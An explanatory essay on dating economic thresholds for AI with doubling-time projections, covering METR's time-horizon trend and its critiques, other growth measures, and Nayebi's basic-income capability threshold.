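# Projecting AI capability with doubling-time scenarios and dating when it crosses economic thresholds

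## What a doubling-time projection is and how it gives a date

A doubling-time projection dates a future event by assuming steady exponential growth. For example, it can be used to estimate the year when AI will be capable enough to pay for a basic income or do a month of skilled work. The forecaster picks a number to represent AI capability, assumes that it doubles at a fixed interval, and counts the doublings between today's value and the value required. The arithmetic is the same as for compound interest or population growth.

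In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), Nayebi, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how productive AI must become before public revenue from it could fund payments to all adults totaling 11% of national output. He found that AI would reach that threshold in about 2028, 2031, 2038 or 2052 if its productivity doubled every 1, 2, 5 or 10 years, respectively.

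### From a doubling time to a date

The capability measure is the quantity that the forecaster assumes will double. Doubling has to be meaningful for this quantity, which rules out most exam results, because a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly cannot double its score. Nayebi's measure is the productivity of AI on tasks that machines can already do, with the productivity of pre-AI automation set at 1. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the time horizon. This is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

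The doubling time, T, is how long the measure takes to double. The starting level, C₀, is its value on the date t₀ from which the projection runs. The threshold, C*, is the level at which the economic result becomes possible, and the crossing date, t*, is when the projected measure first reaches that level. The result may not follow, since a government could decline to pay a basic income even after the crossing date for one.

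After one doubling time the measure stands at 2 × C₀, after two at 4 × C₀, and after n at 2ⁿ × C₀. A span of t − t₀ years holds (t − t₀)/T doublings, so

C(t) = C₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/T)

On ordinary graph paper this curve runs almost flat for a long time and then shoots up, which makes it hard to read and harder to extend by eye. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. Taking logarithms to base 2 of both sides gives

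log₂ C(t) = log₂ C₀ + (t − t₀)/T

and this is the equation of a straight line. It climbs by one doubling every T years, so its slope is 1/T. Saying that the doubling time is constant and saying that the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale are two ways of making one claim.

The line also lets us estimate T from data. In principle, two measurements are enough, since T is the time between them divided by the number of doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a time horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. That is a 3,300-fold rise, or 11.7 doublings in about six years, or about one every six months. This calculation ignores the measurements in between, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all their frontier models and got 207 days. METR (2026) put the figure at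 196 days after revising its set of tasks.

To find the crossing date, set C(t) equal to C* and solve for t:

t* = t₀ + T × log₂(C*/C₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings, N, so the formula shortens to t* = t₀ + N × T. N does not have to be a whole number. For example, a threshold six times the starting level is about 2.6 doublings away.

In an invented example, the threshold is 8 times the starting level, so the measure must double three times to reach it (2³ = 8). The last column shows the wait if the threshold turns out to be 16 times the starting level.

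| Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for an 8-fold threshold | Wait for a 16-fold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 3 years | 4 years |
| 2 years | 41% | 6 years | 8 years |
| 5 years | 15% | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10 years | 7% | 30 years | 40 years |

Even in the slowest row, the measure grows by 7% a year, which would be very fast for a national economy. At the other end, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that a 7-month doubling time means more than threefold growth each year and more than 1,000-fold growth in six years. At that pace, the measure would reach an 8-fold threshold in 21 months.

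### Which measure is doubling

The formula uses only the ratio C*/C₀, so the units cancel and the projected date is the same whether the forecaster measures time horizons in minutes or months.

The date also stays the same under a change of measure if the new measure is a fixed power of the old one. Suppose that productivity rises with the cube root of the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, productivity doubles every 21 months. An 8-fold threshold in the horizon becomes a 2-fold threshold in productivity, and both are reached in 21 months. A forecaster who takes the doubling time from one measure and the threshold from the other will get the wrong date. For example, three doublings of productivity would take 63 months, but using the horizon's 7-month doubling time would give 21. Nayebi warns against this, treating task-length tests as leading indicators of economic productivity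 and not as direct estimates of it.

If one measure is not a fixed power of the other, they cannot both follow straight lines, and the projected date depends on which one is used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives some reason to think that this happens with time horizons. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold rise. A model whose underlying ability improved steadily would cross the flat stretch quickly, and a doubling time measured there would be too short for projecting later progress. The method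 is still usable, but a doubling is a fair unit of progress only where someone has checked that each doubling requires about the same gain in ability.

### How far each input moves the date

The wait until a threshold is crossed is N × T, where N is the number of doublings needed and T is the doubling time. If T is 10% longer than the forecaster believed, the wait is 10% longer, whatever the threshold. The delay in months is greater for thresholds that are more doublings away. One extra month on T delays a threshold three doublings away by three months, and a threshold ten doublings away by ten months.

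The threshold and the starting level, by contrast, affect the date through a logarithm. Doubling the threshold or halving the starting level adds one doubling, which delays the date by T. More generally, an error by a factor of k in either one shifts the date by T × log₂ k, however far away the threshold is.

When growth is fast, a large error in measured capability moves the projected date only slightly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that if every measured time horizon were wrong by a factor of 10, the arrival date of a given capability would move by only about 2 years. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at a doubling time of 7 months. But with a doubling time of 5 years, the same error would move the date by nearly 17 years.

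In Nayebi's model, increasing AI's running costs from 50% to 75% of its revenue raises the threshold by about 60%. Productivity needs about two-thirds of a doubling to make up that increase. This delays the crossing by 3 to 7 years if productivity doubles every 5 to 10 years, but by only eight months if it doubles every year. The slower the growth someone expects, the more a dispute about costs or taxes changes their projected date.

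Which input needs more careful measurement depends on how well each is known. For time horizons, the doubling time T is known better than the starting level C₀. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's measured time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying all the measurements by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the error changes C₀ but barely affects T.

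*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The estimated doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

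An error of a factor of 2.3 in the level is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the crossing date by 1.2 × T. A 10% error in the doubling time moves it by 0.1 × N × T. These are equal at N = 12, a threshold about 4,000 times the starting level. Most economic thresholds are much nearer than that, so on these figures the error in the level moves their crossing dates more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the slope wrong too.

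The forecaster also has to decide where the line starts. The last model measured may be off the trend, even though it is the natural place to start. In Kwa and colleagues' data, o3 was above the fitted line, so a projection that starts from o3 gives an earlier date than one that starts from the line's value on that day. If the latest model is 50% above the line, the two dates differ by about 0.6 of a doubling time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that the capabilities they track are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so the starting level is not getting easier to determine.

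### A threshold that moves

So far the threshold has stood still while capability climbed towards it. It may climb as well. Suppose that it starts N doublings above the starting level and itself doubles every Th years. After w years capability has gained w/T doublings and the threshold has gained w/Th. They meet when the difference between the two equals N, so

w = N / (1/T − 1/Th)

The denominator is the rate at which the gap closes, in doublings per year. With N = 3 and T = 2 years, capability reaches a fixed threshold in 6 years. The wait is 7.5 years if the threshold doubles every 10 years, 12 years if it doubles every 4 years, and 30 years if it doubles every 2.5 years. As T approaches Th, the wait grows without limit, and capability never reaches the threshold if it doubles no faster than the threshold does. If the threshold halves every 10 years, the rates add and the wait falls to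 5 years.

The date is also more sensitive to capability's doubling time when the threshold is rising. If the threshold doubles every 2.5 years, lengthening capability's doubling time from 2 years to 2.25 extends the wait from 30 years to 67. With a fixed threshold, the same change would add nine months.

Nayebi's threshold rises slowly, as the 0.34 power of the economy's general productivity, which Nayebi assumes grows 1.1% a year. The threshold therefore rises less than 0.4% a year and doubles in about 185 years. This lengthens the wait by about 6% in the 10-year scenario and about 0.5% in the 1-year scenario. A forecaster could reasonably ignore so small an effect, but ignoring the drift would be much riskier for a threshold that depends on something that changes quickly, such as what AI's competitors can do or what customers expect.

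### Why an uncertain rate pushes the average date later

Nobody knows the future growth rate, and putting the best guess into the formula underestimates the average wait.

Suppose the threshold is three doublings away and the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 doublings a year. The wait is the number of doublings divided by the rate, so it is 6 years at the slow rate and 2 years at the fast one, an average of 4 years. Using the average rate of 1 doubling a year instead gives a wait of 3 years. The results differ because lowering the rate from 1 to 0.5 lengthens the wait by 3 years, while raising it from 1 to 1.5 shortens the wait by only 1 year.

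The same gap appears with real estimates. In its 2025 post, METR was fairly confident that time horizons were growing by somewhere between 1 and 4 doublings a year. A threshold three doublings away would take 36 months to reach at the slowest of those rates and 9 months at the fastest, an average of about 22 months. At the midpoint rate of 2.5 doublings a year, it would take about 14 months.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to average doubling times instead of rates, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time. Rates of 0.5 and 1.5 doublings a year correspond to doubling times of 24 and 8 months, which average 16 months, so three doublings take 48 months on average, the correct 4 years. The other is to report the median date, which is as likely to be too early as too late. If the rate is as likely to be above 1 doubling a year as below it, the wait for three doublings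 is as likely to be under 3 years as over.

The median doesn't show how long the late tail can be. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2 doublings a year. The median wait is still 3 years, but there is a one in twenty chance that it exceeds 30, and the average wait is infinite, because rates close to zero give waits with no upper bound. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a result of the same form for growth with no fixed doubling time, in which AI speeds up AI research and capability can become infinite within a finite time. Whether that happens depends on the strength of this feedback, which is uncertain around its critical value. Among the cases in which it does happen, they get a median wait of 17.3 months, a 7% chance of waiting more than ten years, and again an infinite mean. They offer these numbers to illustrate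 the mathematics. In both models the tail is long because the forecaster cannot rule out extremely slow progress.

The same beliefs can give a long average wait and a short median wait, so two people who agree can quote different dates. A forecast of "about 2030" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether it is based on the average or the median.

### Scenario and forecast

A scenario gives the year in which capability would cross a threshold if it started at a given level and doubled at a fixed interval, such as every 5 years. The year follows from these inputs by arithmetic, so the scenario cannot be wrong in the way a prediction can. A forecast assigns a probability to each date, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely each set of inputs is.

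Nayebi's four dates are scenarios with no probabilities attached. Nayebi presents the model as a stress test for public policy and says it is not a forecast of AI timelines. A reader who treats the middle of the four dates as the most likely is adding an assumption that Nayebi did not make.

The projected date depends heavily on the probability given to each scenario. In the invented example of an 8-fold threshold, doubling times of 1, 2, 5 and 10 years give waits of 3, 6, 15 and 30 years. An optimist about AI progress might assign these scenarios probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The median wait is then 6 years and the average is 9, with the slowest scenario contributing a third of the average despite its 10% probability. A forecaster who uses the same scenarios but reverses the probabilities gets a median of 15 years and an average of 18.

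Kwa and colleagues projected when AI would have a time horizon of one month. They randomly perturbed their data thousands of times, refitted the line each time, and recorded the crossing dates. These dates centred on mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers only the noise in the measurements and some choices of method. Kwa and colleagues are more uncertain about whether the trend will change and whether results on test tasks carry over to real ones, and they expect the errors of real forecasts to be larger than the interval suggests. The interval is best read as the uncertainty that would remain if the straight line were sure to continue.

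## How fast AI capability has been doubling, by different measures

METR has fitted its straight line several times, and its estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to under four. Other measures of AI progress have quite different doubling times. The computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every five and a half months, while one measure of how well language models predict text would take about nine years to double. These figures mostly don't contradict each other, because they describe different things.

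### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR begins with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them. One of the shortest, at 3 seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An 8-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

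METR measures how long the tasks take by paying skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human times.

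The people METR pays are new to the code they work on. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, someone who knew the code well would finish a two-hour task on METR's scale in 7 to 24 minutes.

AI systems then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the first paper, and METR marks every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is human-level performance. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each system's results:

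p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the system's chance of completing it, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best match the system's record.

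The curve's steepness determines how much shorter the horizon becomes when we require a higher success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50%. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes might have an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, which is five times shorter. On the same curve, it would have a 36% chance of completing a 220-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a task of about nine hours.

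That last figure mirrors the 80% horizon only because the formula is symmetric. METR (2026) acknowledges that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. As a result, extra successes on very hard tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon by flattening its whole curve. This is a reason to distrust the 80% horizon of any single system, but the trends are almost the same, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

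A system with a two-hour horizon may succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's web page of running measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. AI systems are usually several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long they work.

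The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025. To see how much this depended on their particular tasks, they randomly resampled the tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitted the line each time, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The statisticians Fithian and Drew Nguyen note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding about the models, not a product of the estimation procedure. METR also tried fitting linear growth and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a specific date, but the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either.

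### From seven months to under four

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, dropped 15 and revised the wording or the human times of 53. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. It then re-estimated 14 models and compared the doubling times on the two sets, with 95% intervals where it had them:

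| Models included | Old set, 170 tasks | New set, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is the same on both task sets partly because METR kept the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The drop in doubling time from Kwa and colleagues' 207 days to 196 seems to have come from adding newer models, since the old tasks also give 196.

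The second row shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. On the new set, the first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released these models 29 months apart, so the old horizons imply 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months, and the new ones imply 5.9, or one every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers the new set an improvement.

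In both columns, later starting dates give shorter doubling times. The estimate for models since 2024 covers the shortest period and METR gives no interval for it, so I would put less weight on it than on the estimate since 2023. The choice of estimate has a large effect on projected dates. A threshold three doublings away takes 20 months to reach at 207 days per doubling, 13 months at 131, and 9 months at 89.

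By the spring of 2026, the leading model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails enough of the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

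The doubling time is uncertain because the last data point is uncertain. Lee gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes in March 2023. Going from there to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 takes 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was actually 5 hours, the doubling time was 5.6 months, and if it was 66 hours, 3.5 months. METR's trend line is less sensitive to the last point because it also uses the models in between, but those models don't help much in determining whether progress sped up in the last few months.

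METR's November 2026 update added the longer tasks it needed. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), or roughly tenfold growth a year. That is between January's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the faster pace has continued on longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, they added tasks that would take people far longer than the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, and found models weaker at work that calls for judgment.

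### Two re-examinations of the method

Two analyses from late 2026 test different parts of this procedure. ErnestScribbler examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. METR's task lengths leave out failed attempts, but in Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more. A task that half the professionals could not finish is probably harder than the times of the successful half suggest. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

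Such a correction hardly affects the doubling time. In the worst case, the oldest model's horizon rises by 28% and the newest model's by 47%. The newest then gains about a fifth of a doubling relative to the oldest, on top of the 11.7 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, so the doubling time falls by less than 2%. All of ErnestScribbler's variations changed it by less than 10%.

An error that grows with task length could change the line's slope. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would seem to take less time than an ordinary professional needs, recent models' horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's. A twofold understatement at the long end would miss one doubling. The correction would be about 8% for a line that starts in 2019, and larger for one that starts in 2023.

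The robustness also applies only to changes in the human times, since ErnestScribbler varied those and kept METR's tasks. METR's change of tasks in January shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, more than any of these variations did.

Fithian and Nguyen asked whether the time a task takes humans is the right scale for its difficulty. They let the curve relating human time to difficulty take any shape in which longer tasks were not easier on average, and it turned out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

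To check that the bend was real, they held out a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the held-out families. Their predictions beat those of a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 scores they computed. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave almost the same curves, so the correction barely changes the latest horizons.

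Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each system's ability as a single number, without converting it into minutes. When they stretched and shifted this scale to match METR's plot, the two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's published horizons were closer to these ability estimates than to Fithian and Nguyen's own corrected horizons. I think this supports METR's trend, which appears to show a steady rise in ability at software tasks, but the claim that a given ability corresponds to a given number of minutes seems weaker.

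The units matter most when someone extrapolates the trend. METR's January tasks take up to about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length at the same rate for longer tasks, such as those that take a month. If difficulty rises more slowly past that point, horizons will jump from weeks to months with little gain in ability. If it rises faster, horizons will stall while ability keeps growing.

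Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's January data and found that they described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A doubling time is a fair summary of past growth under any of these curves, but it stays constant only if growth is exponential.

### An index that rises without doubling

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model, without using how long tasks take humans. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and developers do not run every model on every one, so the index cannot simply average the results. Instead, it estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It fits all these values together to reproduce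 the published results as closely as possible. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with them.

The score has no natural zero, so it can show that one model is 10 points above another but not that it is twice as capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The index therefore has no doubling time of its own. A forecaster can use it to measure progress in points per year, but needs another measure to convert points into doublings.

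METR's horizons can serve as that measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rose by 15 points in a year, the horizon would double three times, or once every four months. The rule is based on models that METR has tested, so it is least reliable for the newest ones. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based this on a similar index that Anthropic keeps for its own models, which also appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR trusted its January task set only up to 16 hours, well below even the low end of Todd's estimate.

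An index built from many benchmarks depends on what those benchmarks cover, just as much as a set of software tasks does. Epoch AI checked several measures of AI progress for acceleration and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct results, because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data there and could have missed it. Using the recent doubling time for software tasks as the pace of AI in general means assuming that progress in other areas has kept up.

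### Computing power, chips and prediction error

Some forecasters measure the inputs to AI rather than its capabilities. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025), which presents the same basic-income model as the paper introduced above, lists several such measures to justify its range of doubling times.

One measure is the computation used to train leading models, which had grown 4.6-fold a year since 2010 according to the source Nayebi used. The doubling time is ln 2/ln 4.6 = 0.45 years, or about five and a half months. Another measure is chip performance, which doubled about every 2.3 years, or grew 35% a year. If both trends held over the same period, better chips accounted for only about a fifth of the doublings in training compute. The rest must have come from developers using more chips, running them for longer or using them more efficiently.

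This makes chip performance a poor stand-in for the growth of AI, even though it seems like the most reliable of these measures. The two trends also have different limits, because AI can grow faster than chip performance only while developers keep spending more on chips and electricity and running the chips for longer.

Nayebi's slowest figure comes from a calculation that links compute to test loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text that it did not see in training. In published experiments the loss fell roughly as the 0.05 power of compute. Nayebi treats the matching improvement as a gain in capability. With compute growing 4.6-fold a year, capability then grows by a factor of

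4.6^0.05 = 1.079

each year, or 7.9%. It doubles in ln 2/ln 1.079, which is about 9.1 years.

The same answer follows from the rule that raising a measure to a fixed power divides its doubling time by the exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, one doubling of capability in this sense takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings of compute, a millionfold increase. At about 0.45 years per doubling, that takes about 9.1 years. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the doubling time would be about 4.5 years.

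This calculation probably understates how quickly AI has become more useful. It gives a rise in capability of about 58% over six years, while METR's time horizon rose 3,300-fold in the six years from GPT-2 to o3. The two figures are consistent, because a small improvement in predicting text can make the difference between a model that can't write a working program and one that can. But the loss is a poor guide to which abilities appear as it improves. The calculation also counts only the gains from greater scale and leaves out better training methods, including the reinforcement learning that Epoch AI connects with recent progress in programming and mathematics.

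Nayebi cites a seven-month doubling time for task length, which is now out of date. METR's estimate fell to 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023, and then to 3.6 months. The chip and compute figures are the trends Nayebi's sources reported as of 2025.

### Why the doubling times cannot be averaged

Put side by side, the figures look like a wild disagreement:

| Measure | What a doubling means | Doubling time | Growth per year |
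|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, models since 2023 | Even odds on software tasks twice as long | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Training compute | Twice as many calculations to train a leading model | 5.5 months | 4.6-fold |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | Even odds on software tasks twice as long | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Chip performance | Twice as many calculations per second | 2.3 years | 1.35-fold |
| Loss-based capability | Prediction error cut in half | 9.1 years | 1.08-fold |

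Only the two time-horizon rows estimate the same kind of quantity, and even they cover different years and tasks. The other rows measure different things, so they could all be exactly right at once, and the column's average or median would not describe any of them. For example, a developer could double its training compute and get a worse model if the training went badly. A model's time horizon could double without businesses producing more if they had no use for longer software tasks.

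Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there is no scale for AI capability on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. We would need such a scale to say how fast capability is growing. Everything we can measure is related to capability but not identical to it, so a smooth curve in the measure could reflect very uneven growth in the underlying ability, or the reverse. The flat stretch Fithian and Nguyen found is a small, measured example of this mismatch.

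I think Lewis's argument is a stronger objection to statements like "AI capability doubles every four months" than to dating a threshold. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will complete week-long software tasks can use the time horizon directly, without a universal scale. Dating a threshold is harder when the threshold and the trend use different measures. Nayebi's threshold for a basic income is a level of productivity, which none of the measures in the table tracks, so a forecaster also has to specify how one of them relates to productivity.

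We can work out what link each of Nayebi's scenarios implies. Suppose that every doubling of the time horizon raises AI's productivity on automated tasks by the same percentage. If horizons double every four months, they double three times in a year. For productivity to double in that year, each of those three doublings has to raise it by 26%, because 1.26³ = 2. The other scenarios need less:

| Productivity doubles every | Gain per horizon doubling, at 7 months each | Gain per horizon doubling, at 4 months each |
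|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 26% |
| 2 years | 22% | 12% |
| 5 years | 8% | 5% |
| 10 years | 4% | 2% |

METR's faster recent estimates make the one-year scenario less demanding than it was when Nayebi proposed it, but they do not show that it is correct. If each doubling of the task horizon adds only 2% to productivity, the ten-year scenario is correct even with horizons growing eightfold a year. Nayebi considers it far from certain which growth law would fit all the tasks AI could automate, so his model uses four doubling times.

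## The AI capability needed to fund a public transfer

According to Nayebi's formula, AI must become about 5.6 times as productive as pre-AI automation before the public's share of AI income could pay every US adult $1,000 a month. The figure comes from a standard growth model with one added factor and can be checked on a calculator. Recalculating it also shows that, with the tax and cost figures he uses, no economy could reach the state the formula describes.

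### An economy made of tasks

The model treats national output, Y, as the product of many tasks, all of them necessary. Machines and software do a fraction ᾱ of the tasks, called the automated share, and people do the rest. The economy spreads its capital, K, evenly over the automated tasks and its workers, L, evenly over the others. Nayebi took this structure from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which builds on a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira.

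How much a gain in one kind of task raises total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0.66, the value Nayebi uses, a 10% fall in the relative price of automated tasks leads the economy to use only about 7% more of them relative to human tasks, so their share of spending falls. With any elasticity below 1, the tasks that improve fastest shrink as a share of spending and the slow ones limit overall growth, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

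Output is

Y = A × [ᾱ^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1 − ᾱ)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A is general productivity and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. With σ = 0.66, ρ is −0.515. The first term in the bracket belongs to the automated tasks and the second to the human ones. Because ρ is negative, the outer exponent 1/ρ is negative too, so a larger bracket means a smaller output. That is easy to overlook.

To this Nayebi adds a capability factor, γ, which equals 1 for pre-AI automation. It multiplies the automated share wherever that share appears in the first term:

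Y = A × [(γᾱ)^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1 − ᾱ)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

He holds ᾱ fixed and assumes no new kinds of work appear. He intends this as a worst case, in which AI income has to fund the transfer without help from new jobs.

### From the government's budget to a threshold

In a competitive market, the owner of a machine earns what one more machine would add to output. Multiplying that by the number of machines and dividing by output gives the capital-income share, R:

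R = (γᾱ)^(1−ρ) × (A × K/Y)^ρ

The government captures a fraction Θ of this income through taxes or ownership, after a fraction c has gone on running costs such as computing, training and safety work. To pay for a transfer worth a fraction b of output, it needs

Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ b

The capital-output ratio, K/Y, still needs a value. Nayebi assumes that the economy invests a constant fraction s of its output, that capital wears out at a rate δ, and that output grows at a rate g. Under those assumptions K/Y settles at κ̄ = s/(e^g − 1 + δ). Putting κ̄ into the expression for R and solving for γ gives the threshold:

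γ* = [b / (Θ(1 − c) × ᾱ^(1−ρ) × (Aκ̄)^ρ)]^σ

The same formula is easier to read in another arrangement. Let S stand for b/(Θ(1 − c)), the capital-income share that the budget requires. Then

γ* = (1/ᾱ) × S^σ × (Aκ̄)^(1−σ)

These are Nayebi's values for the United States:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, b | 11% of GDP | $12,000 a year for each adult, about $3.1 trillion |
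| Public capture, Θ | 14.5% | Midpoint of estimates of the effective federal corporate tax rate |
| Running costs, c | 60% | An outside estimate of OpenAI's gross margin |
| Automated share, ᾱ | 42% | Employers' forecast for 2027 |
| Elasticity, σ | 0.66 | Midpoint of published estimates, 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Investment, s | 22% of GDP | US figure for 2023 |
| Depreciation, δ | 5.6% a year | US private fixed assets |
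| Productivity growth, g | 1.1% a year | Official projection to 2034 |
| Productivity level, A | 1.08 in 2025 | Official index, with 2017 set at 1 |

The capital-output ratio is 0.22/(0.011 + 0.056), or 3.28, and multiplying by A gives 3.54. The required share is S = 0.11/(0.145 × 0.40) = 1.90. So

γ* = (1/0.42) × 1.90^0.66 × 3.54^0.34 = 2.38 × 1.53 × 1.54 = 5.6

which is about two and a half doublings above the starting level of 1.

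### What moves the threshold

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at Nayebi's values, gives these thresholds:

| Changed input | Threshold, γ* |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Public capture 9% | 7.7 |
| Public capture 33% | 3.2 |
| Running costs 20% | 3.5 |
| Running costs 75% | 7.6 |
| Automated share 34% | 6.9 |
| Elasticity 0.45 | 6.4 |
| Elasticity 0.87 | 4.9 |
| Investment 40% of GDP | 6.8 |
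| Depreciation 30% a year | 3.3 |

Nayebi stresses capture most. Raising it from 14.5% to 33% cuts the threshold by 42%, which he rounds to a half. He also finds diminishing returns above 50%, which is right in absolute terms. With costs at 60%, going from half to full public ownership lowers γ* only from 2.5 to 1.6. Measured in doublings, however, the returns are constant. Each doubling of capture lowers the required capability by 0.66 of a doubling, so going from 50% to 100% brings the crossing date forward by exactly as much as going from 14.5% to 29%.

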